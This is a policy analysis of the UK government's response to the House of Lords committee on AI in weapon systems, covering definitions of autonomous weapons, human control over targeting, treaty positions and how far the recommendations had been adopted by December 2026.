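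Finally, the government expected hostile states to use legal instruments and diplomatic pressure to restrain British research while continuing their own. Minto said that a swift international agreement "would be a gift to our adversaries". The Earl of Erroll gave the best example in the debate, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Britain had signed but several major military powers, including an ally, had not. The example shows that a treaty can bind its members while leaving their rivals free, but not that a national definition would do the same, because a definition doesn't prohibit anything by itself.

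Browne cited Mariarosaria Taddeo's evidence to remind Minto that vagueness can help unscrupulous states too. Clement-Jones asked Minto to explain how new international law would threaten British defence interests, and Minto said he would write to him.

### "Fully autonomous" without a definition

Clement-Jones thought the lack of a definition was convenient for ministers because it allowed them to assert that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Minto made the same assertion later that afternoon.

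Ministers had not always given this assurance. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, noted that Goldie had twice avoided it in an earlier Lords debate, saying only that Britain did not use systems that employ lethal force "without context appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK found this less reassuring because the government might consider it appropriate in some contexts to have no human in the loop.

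In 2024 the government combined the two statements. Its submission to the United Nations, *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, describes fully autonomous weapons as those operating "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". This is in practice a definition, although ministers had declined to adopt one. The United Nations published the report for which the submission was written, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), on 1 July.

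Like the test Paul Lincoln had used at the September hearing, the government's definition of a fully autonomous weapon is so narrow that hardly any weapon could meet it. The definition also leaves the MOD to judge whether human involvement suits the context, so the assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons means that the MOD is satisfied with its own controls.

Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for the Labour opposition, understood the legal worry about a narrow definition but said that "defence is rarely an ideal area for ambiguity". As a compromise, she asked whether the government would consider an agreed framework with allies if it found a definition unhelpful. Such a framework could give allies and manufacturers a common vocabulary without creating a one-sentence definition for treaty campaigners to use. It would be less useful to Parliament if it left open which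 weapons count as fully autonomous. Minto did not take up the idea in his reply.

### Control and involvement

The government seemed to agree with the committee on human control. It promised "meaningful human control" and accepted that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But it said it would exercise that control through context-appropriate human involvement. The committee used "control" to mean that a person has enough power over a weapon to answer for what it does, whereas someone can be involved in a process and have very little power over the result.

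The MOD takes a broad view of human involvement, counting the many points at which qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" a system. These include policy and testing before a weapon goes into use, target selection and monitoring during an operation, and investigations afterwards. Some of these people never deploy the weapon themselves. Nobody has to watch it in real time either, since the MOD had written in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) that control could consist of setting a system's operating limits in advance. It gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a human could react.

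In its 2024 reply, the government said that an engagement at sea, or a high-speed air defence system, might warrant more autonomy than was appropriate "in a complex urban environment". The distinction is sensible, if limited. There are usually fewer civilians at sea, and a missile flying at a warship is easier to identify than a fighter in a crowded street. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee had also accepted that the level of human involvement would vary.

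But the contrast implies only that a weapon in a city needs more human involvement than one at sea, not how much either needs. The MOD could let a drone search a city street unsupervised for ten minutes without contradicting this, provided it gave ships' defences more freedom. Conditions also vary within each setting. A warship near a busy shipping lane has to distinguish its attackers from merchant vessels, and knowing that it is at sea is not enough to determine how carefully it must do so.

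The government described the link between context-appropriate human involvement and meaningful human control in different ways. Minto told the Lords that the MOD would always have context-appropriate involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control", suggesting that the involvement guaranteed the control. The government wrote to the United Nations that the involvement "must result in meaningful human control", enough to satisfy its policies, its ethical principles and IHL. The second version is closer to the committee's view because it recognises that people could be involved and still have inadequate control.

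Several speakers had such a case in mind. Baroness Hodgson referred to Lavender, a system Israel was reportedly using in Gaza to identify targets, with about 20 seconds of human consideration for each. Lavender recommends targets but does not attack them, so it falls outside the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, and a person is plainly involved. But Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argued that the speed of such systems makes "serial acceptances of targets without much scrutiny" the norm. In Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI*, she called this "a far cry from meaningful".

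Attlee described a different failure. He imagined an officer controlling a drone that finds an enemy armoured battalion parked close together in the open, without camouflage, with the crews sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. The officer has read an intelligence summary suggesting that enemy units are losing cohesion, and realises that this one has given up. A drone acting alone might detect only the tanks and attack.

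He then turned to Ukraine, where each side jams the radio links to the other's drones. He said that, "absent any relevant treaty", an army fighting for survival would have to use drones that can choose and attack targets alone, because its remotely controlled ones would stop working. Clement-Jones said that Attlee had in a sense argued against himself. Attlee's two points are compatible, however, if armies under pressure will use fully autonomous weapons even though those weapons make worse decisions.

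Together, Attlee's examples are a hard test for the government's policy. Jamming prevents real-time supervision and leaves only the limits set before launch, which the MOD accepts as a possible form of control. Those limits might confine a drone to enemy tanks in a particular area for one hour, but the surrendered battalion would still fall within them. The government did not explain when, if ever, preset limits would be insufficient.

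### No new treaty, and a narrower nuclear pledge

The government refused to support a swift international agreement, arguing that IHL already covers all weapons, whatever technology they use. It called the GGE the most appropriate forum and listed Britain's work there, including issuing a joint statement with 51 other states and agreeing to a new mandate for the group to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The committee would have accepted non-binding measures, so the two sides differed less over legal form than over urgency and the call to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law.

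Clement-Jones asked whether Britain would back the call by the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross for a treaty by 2026. Minto promised to answer this and other questions in writing. Lord Hamilton, who had signed the committee's report, said he was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen" on tightening international humanitarian law.

The government's choice of forum made his prediction more likely to come true. It told the United Nations that the GGE's consensus rule, which Russia had used as a veto, was crucial because any new rules had to apply to every country likely to build such weapons. Minor argued for negotiating in the General Assembly with whichever states were willing. She noted that NATO members including Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands already supported a binding instrument. Their support suggests that a country can want a treaty and remain a reliable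 ally, though the objection that Russia might stay outside the treaty still stands.

Lord Stevens of Birmingham preferred a third course, which was for more countries to join a 2023 political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

The government promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same. The wording does not rule out AI in the systems that warn and advise leaders, which the committee's proposed ban, read literally, would have excluded. Lisvane complained that ministers had not committed to removing AI entirely.

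Technology's Legal Edge suggested that, on some interpretations, the pledge still allowed a machine to launch nuclear weapons without a human order. That reading is hard to reconcile with political control "at all times". The pledge does less about false warnings, because it settles who makes the decision but not how far that person may rely on what a machine reports. Erroll recalled that faulty sensors had once nearly set off a nuclear war until somebody doubted them. He thought AI might have spotted the error sooner, or might have done the opposite.

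### Promises on people, testing and money

The government agreed to train operators but said, reasonably, that they need less technical knowledge than a software engineer. It was exploring a separate trade of "AI-enabled military operator", possibly with licences and regular recertification.

The government also promised to publish the Ethics Advisory Panel's minutes, membership and terms of reference, and Minto told the Lords in April that it had just done so. The panel had met six times since 2021, most recently in September 2023, when it discussed how three MOD research projects were applying the ethical principles.

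The government's reply on the panel's remit was less satisfactory. It said the remit did not need expanding because the terms of reference already covered autonomous weapons and armed conflict. But it was still considering how far independent experts could examine sensitive military cases, where their advice would matter most. It also called the panel independent, although the MOD's second most senior civil servant chairs it.

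The government said it would assess people and machines working together and retest systems when their surroundings changed, but it said little about the performance it would require. Lisvane found no detail on how the MOD would create standards for data quality or resilience. The committee had also wanted autonomous weapons compared with human operators. The government agreed to study where AI outperforms people, but its priority was to improve the combined team. This may well produce better equipment, but it gives Parliament less help in deciding whether a machine should act alone.

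The government acknowledged that its Article 36 reviews would have to adapt to weapons that learn in use. It also promised a handbook, *Dependable AI in Defence*, to turn the ethical principles into working procedures.

Mitchell doubted that the MOD could buy AI well. He said its officials were used to traditional arms manufacturers and poorly suited to dealing with Silicon Valley. To show how fast the industry moved, he noted that the committee's own report had given the chip designer Nvidia only one footnote and had omitted Anduril, a maker of AI weapons already in use in Ukraine. The government pointed to Commercial X, an MOD unit created to speed up digital purchases, and agreed only to consider an independent body. It admitted that the public sector might not match private pay. Minto promised a new head of AI talent and skills, and careers that could "zigzag" between the public and private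 sectors.

The government said it could not easily publish total AI spending because AI is usually one component of something larger. It compared the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. Stevens took the same view, but Lord St John of Bletso asked how much of the defence budget went to AI weapons. Minto gave figures for AI as a whole. The MOD had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the last financial year and £115 million over three years. He thought the total including AI inside other programmes was "probably" nearer £400 million, but did not say what period that covered. His answer supports both sides of the argument, since the MOD could already report its research spending, but the larger sum was too imprecise to compare from year to year or with another country's.

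### How the reply was received

Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* described a House divided between peers who wanted more caution and those who wanted less. The committee itself was divided. Lord Houghton, speaking for himself, said Britain "would be mad not to proceed" and complained that some witnesses had been "technical doom-mongers". Stevens wanted the Royal Navy to "proceed with speed". Peers agreed much more widely that humans should remain responsible for lethal force, and their sharper disputes were over how far to write that principle into definitions and treaties.

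Outside Parliament, Drone Wars UK found little new in the reply and dismissed it as "a public relations document". It said the government had welcomed recommendations that matched its own plans and rejected the substantial challenges. This criticism is broadly right about the definition and the treaty. But calling the reply a public relations document goes too far, since the group also praised its commitments on testing and legal reviews and had long asked for the kind of guidance the MOD was preparing.

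Schwarz objected to the government's use of the word "responsible". She thought it had become a substitute for ethical argument and divided the world into responsible Western states and irresponsible rivals. Drone Wars UK complained that Britain talked mostly to countries that already agreed with it. The government had listed Israel among 16 "likeminded nations" in a defence AI partnership, while promising to hold to account anyone who used military AI unlawfully or unethically. Critics thought the war in Gaza was an obvious test of that promise, but the government's reply did not mention the war.

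Minor was more generous about Britain's record, crediting it with a decade of constructive contributions to international talks on human control. Her strongest criticism was of the description of a possible treaty as a threat. She wrote in July 2024, after Labour had won a general election, and asked the new ministers, as a first step, to stop speaking against new international law in this way.

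## How far the recommendations were adopted, 2024 to December 2026

The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept its predecessor's policy on autonomous weapons and concentrated on getting AI into the armed forces faster. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026, has continued this approach. That summer, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), John Healey resigned as defence secretary and Dan Jarvis succeeded him, but Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis.

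The table shows what had happened to the main recommendations by December 2026, based on public evidence. The last column lists work the MOD had started before the committee reported, for which the committee can take little credit.

| Recommendation | Result | Evidence | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define autonomous weapons (5) | Refused | The 2024 reply, with no definition since | No |
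| Put the ethical principles into practice (26) | Adopted in written rules | JSP 936, the MOD's rulebook on AI, November 2024 | Yes, from 2022 |
| Meaningful human control (11, 24) | Partly adopted, then disputed | The 2022 policy, which some officials wanted to loosen in 2026 | Yes, from 2022 |
| Review weapons that keep learning (22) | Partly adopted | The "material changes" test of 2024 | At an early stage |
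| Better training data (6) | Partly adopted | An agreement with Ukraine, August 2026 | No |
| Publish annual AI spending (2) | Not adopted | Figures for uncrewed systems only | No |
| Publish the Ethics Advisory Panel's papers (32) | Adopted | Minutes published by April 2024 | No |
| Independent committee on procurement (29) | Not adopted | Changes inside the MOD instead | No |
| Swift international agreement (25) | Refused | The 2024 reply and a Foreign Office answer of October 2026 | No |
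| Ban AI from nuclear command systems (19) | Refused | A narrower pledge of human political control | The pledge dates from 2022 |

### Still no definition

Labour ministers have not adopted either of the committee's definitions of autonomous weapons or written their own. After the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, an MP asked Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate. According to Westminster Brief, he replied that Britain would always comply with the relevant regulations and with international humanitarian law. He did not say which weapons he counted as autonomous.

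The MOD has, however, defined the broader category of autonomous systems. When it began reviewing its regulations in February 2026, it described these systems as ones that can "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making", according to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026), a notice to members of the technology trade body. This does not meet recommendation 5, because it would cover an unarmed survey submarine as well as a missile. But it is loose and does not depend on a particular technology, much like the provisional definition Lord Browne had wanted for weapons. The MOD evidently accepted that companies need to know which systems a rule covers, and the committee had made the same point about policy on weapons. Treaty campaigners would also find a working definition for domestic regulation harder to use, which may be why the MOD was willing to write this one.

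### The rulebook and the review of regulations

The government kept its promise to publish rules on dependable AI. They are in JSP 936, a joint service publication (a set of instructions for the whole of defence). The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, dates version 1.1 to 13 November 2024. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of an AI system, gather evidence that it is safe and lawful, and keep checking it after it enters service. The MOD's main organisations must each appoint a senior officer to answer for the responsible use of AI. Pollard confirmed in October 2025 that the framework was mandatory, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

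These instructions improve on the five principles of 2022 because it is much easier to find a team in breach of an instruction than of a principle. However, outsiders cannot enforce the instructions, and the MOD largely checks its own compliance. The Australian site summarises the British standard in JSP 936 as "appropriate human oversight", a third phrase alongside "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human involvement".

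Targeting still follows older documents. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research body in London, quotes a senior policymaker who thought modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The paper says it was too early to be sure that existing policy was sufficient, because the MOD had not settled what an automated targeting process would look like.

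The Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) had a different purpose from JSP 936. It aimed for a regulatory environment "as permissive and simple as possible", while recognising "the imperative of safety". In July James Cartlidge, the shadow defence secretary, who had given evidence to the Lords as procurement minister, asked how the approval process affected testing. Pollard replied that a bill before Parliament would help by creating regulatory sandboxes, which let developers test under relaxed rules, the UK Defence Journal reported.

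Easier testing could serve the committee's aims, since nobody can show that a weapon is reliable without testing it. But the review covers safety and operating regulations, not Article 36 reviews. The government's public answer on weapons that keep learning is still its February 2024 reference to "material changes", a term it has not defined.

### How the Digital Targeting Web works

The Digital Targeting Web, which the MOD announced in May 2025, is the largest test of the promise of human control. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a set of connected systems in which sensors detect possible threats, "deciders" analyse the information and choose a response, and "effectors" such as aircraft, artillery or armed drones carry it out.

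In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a radar on the ground detects what may be an enemy tank. A system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon nearby. In another example, a warship detects drones approaching an island base and shoots down some of them. Its data goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a fighter jet to destroy the rest.

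The government has promised £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, with a first working version in 2026 and a fuller one in 2027. POST warned that delays to the MOD's underlying digital network could hold it back. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, was fairly positive about progress. It found that the project had strong foundations but that there were gaps in how the MOD was implementing it.

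POST describes the web as supporting human decisions, so it would fall outside the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon. It could still raise the problem that peers saw in Israel's Lavender system, because the value of a person's approval depends on how much time and information they have.

In 2025 the army tested Project Asgard, a digital system for finding and striking distant targets, in Estonia with a human in the loop. But Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* quotes a report in The i Paper that Asgard was technically capable of running without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if ethical and legal considerations changed. The MOD has since given 26 companies contracts for software to help the army with the "Decide" part of targeting, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*.

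In March 2026 the MOD's Defence Targeting Enterprise presented the web's principles to industry. Tollast and his co-authors quote one principle from the slides as "automation by default, human by exception". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in November that documents it had obtained used the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". The difference matters a little, because "automation" could mean that software moves data between headquarters, while "autonomous" suggests that machines make choices.

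Neither version proves that the MOD intends to let machines fire without permission, because approving a strike may be one of the exceptions. But both are hard to reconcile with recommendation 11, which called for human control to be embedded at every stage. Under the MOD's principle, a planner would need a reason to include a person, whereas the committee would have included one unless there was a reason not to.

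Another principle on the slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues thought this misunderstood the purpose of safeguards, since legal reviews and technical checks add steps that take time. They are right that the checks take time, though lawyers can spare a commander some delay later by settling in advance which sites are off limits. The principle becomes dangerous if officials treat any check that slows an attack as a failure.

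### The dispute over optional human involvement

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets. The newspaper said some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

Al Carns, the armed forces minister, had told the newspaper after a drone industry summit in Latvia, "I always say there must be a human in the loop." But he added that forces needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", since "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He insisted that this was consistent with government policy and that Britain would stick to its strict rules.

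Carns had a point about the wording of the policy. The 2022 statement never required a human in the loop, and a commander who set limits in advance could comply with it while sending a drone to find its own targets in a defined area. The proposal to make human involvement itself optional, which the newspaper attributed to unnamed officials and not to Carns, would go much further. It would allow weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, which Britain told the United Nations in 2024 it did not intend to develop.

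Carns also said that some British weapons already had significant autonomy, such as missile systems that "can fly forward and identify targets and strike them". If such a missile needs no operator after launch, it is fully autonomous under the committee's definition but not the government's.

The policy had not formally changed by August, when Tollast and colleagues still described context-appropriate involvement as the British way of achieving meaningful human control. Drone Wars UK called that commitment "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The dispute gives the criticism some support, since the minister could consider taking the human out of the loop without needing a new policy.

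### The case for speed and the case for limits

Britain's most senior military officer warned in June that the country risked losing future wars unless it adopted AI much faster, according to *UK defence chief* (Koopman, 2026). Another senior military official had said in a lecture the previous December that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine", the Financial Times reported. The military argument is partly about self-defence, because a force that takes hours to find and strike targets may lose its own guns and headquarters to opponents who can do so in minutes.

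Tollast and colleagues explain that in counter-terrorism campaigns, planned operations might come once every few weeks, and ministers got used to being closely involved in sensitive ones. A war with Russia could bring hundreds of strikes a day while the enemy attacked communications. Ministers could not consider each one, so junior commanders would have to decide on most. One European general wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds around the clock, which is more than any staff could do by hand.

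Critics reply that a check is worth little without enough time to make it. *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, an article from Queen Mary University of London, points out that IHL requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to make sure that the target is military. It argues that this takes human judgement. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. But she thought that doing so could put heavy pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, predicted in Computer Weekly that faster targeting "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties".

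The wars of 2026 provided evidence for both sides. In the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, some reports put the number of strikes in the first 12 hours at nearly 900. One strike hit a school in Minab and reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Tollast and his co-authors note that the strike has been blamed on human error. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) cites reports that an algorithm using out-of-date data identified a school as a target, and that the people overseeing it missed the mistake. On either account, human involvement did not prevent the attack, which supports the committee's view that people can be involved without being in control.

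There is less evidence on weapons that act alone. Cole and Wilkinson report that in July a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented deaths of this kind in Ukraine. In May two Ukrainian drones had accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference, but one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, perhaps after jamming disrupted them. Earl Attlee had told the Lords that jamming would push armies towards autonomous drones. If the Latvian theory is correct, jamming may also cause those drones to hit the wrong target.

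The case for speed is therefore stronger when a delay would lose a ship or leave a jammed drone useless than when planners listed a building as a target weeks earlier and have time to check whether it has become a school. Some military practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that safeguards were an unacceptable risk against enemies who ignored the rules. Yet Tollast and colleagues also note that the campaigns in Gaza and Iran, both historic in speed and scale, had not so far produced a strategic victory. The effect of the technology is also hard to separate from that of other choices, since the Pentagon had cut its civilian protection offices.

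### Openness, money and procurement

The MOD had published the Ethics Advisory Panel's minutes by April 2024, one of the clearest changes to follow from the committee's work. However, the panel has reportedly not met since December 2025. If so, it did not meet while the MOD was presenting its targeting principles to industry or while officials were discussing optional human involvement, and Parliament has no minutes from that period to examine.

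The MOD has been less open about individual programmes. Drone Wars UK compiled what it believed was the first public list of British military AI projects, including Asgard and systems for the navy, the air force and military intelligence. The group says the MOD refused to give details. Some of the information must be sensitive, as the committee accepted, but without details outsiders have no good way to check how the rules in JSP 936 work in practice.

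The government still publishes no annual figure for AI spending. When an MP asked how much of a promised £4 billion for autonomous systems it had spent since July 2024, Pollard replied that the MOD had spent more than £450 million on uncrewed systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Cole and Wilkinson put the allocation for autonomous systems in the 2026 Defence Investment Plan at over $6.6 billion by 2030. Neither figure shows the AI spending the committee asked about, because a remotely piloted drone counts as uncrewed even if it contains no AI, while the AI inside a crewed aircraft is not counted.

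The MOD reorganised its procurement but did not create the independent committee that the Lords had proposed. Its new National Armaments Director Group helps lead the Digital Targeting Web, and it has opened a centre in Swindon to develop and test drones with industry, according to Drone Wars UK. Carns told the Commons in December 2025 that the government was working "exceptionally hard" to buy uncrewed systems faster, according to Westminster Brief's *Uncrewed Defence Systems* (2025). The war in Ukraine, which ministers cited, explains this urgency better than the Lords report does. In November 2026 RUSI was still urging the MOD to fix shortages of digital skills among the people who design, check and operate the Digital Targeting Web.

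The committee's request for better data has had a more concrete result. On 24 August 2026 Burnham signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. This should ease the shortage of real examples that the committee identified, but data from one war will not solve the problem of unfamiliar landscapes that General Copinger-Symes raised.

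### Britain abroad

Britain has stayed active in international talks but has not taken up the committee's call for a swift agreement. In October 2026 Stuart Anderson, a Conservative MP, asked how the government was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran replied that Britain had co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI in the military domain and contributed to the secretary-general's report that followed. It was also co-sponsoring the REAIM series of international meetings on responsible military AI and working with NATO, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026).

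According to The Cove, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of meaningful human control in September 2025 at the GGE, the forum Britain had said it preferred. Britain uses the same phrase, so the wording is no longer much of an obstacle. But the British dispute of 2026 suggests that Tsvetelina van Benthem's warning about the phrase applies even within one government.

In 2026 POST found that no international law explicitly mentioned the use of AI in war. In her answer, Kumaran described discussions of "practical risk-reduction measures" but did not commit to a new treaty. None of the work she listed would commit Britain to the prohibition in recommendation 25.
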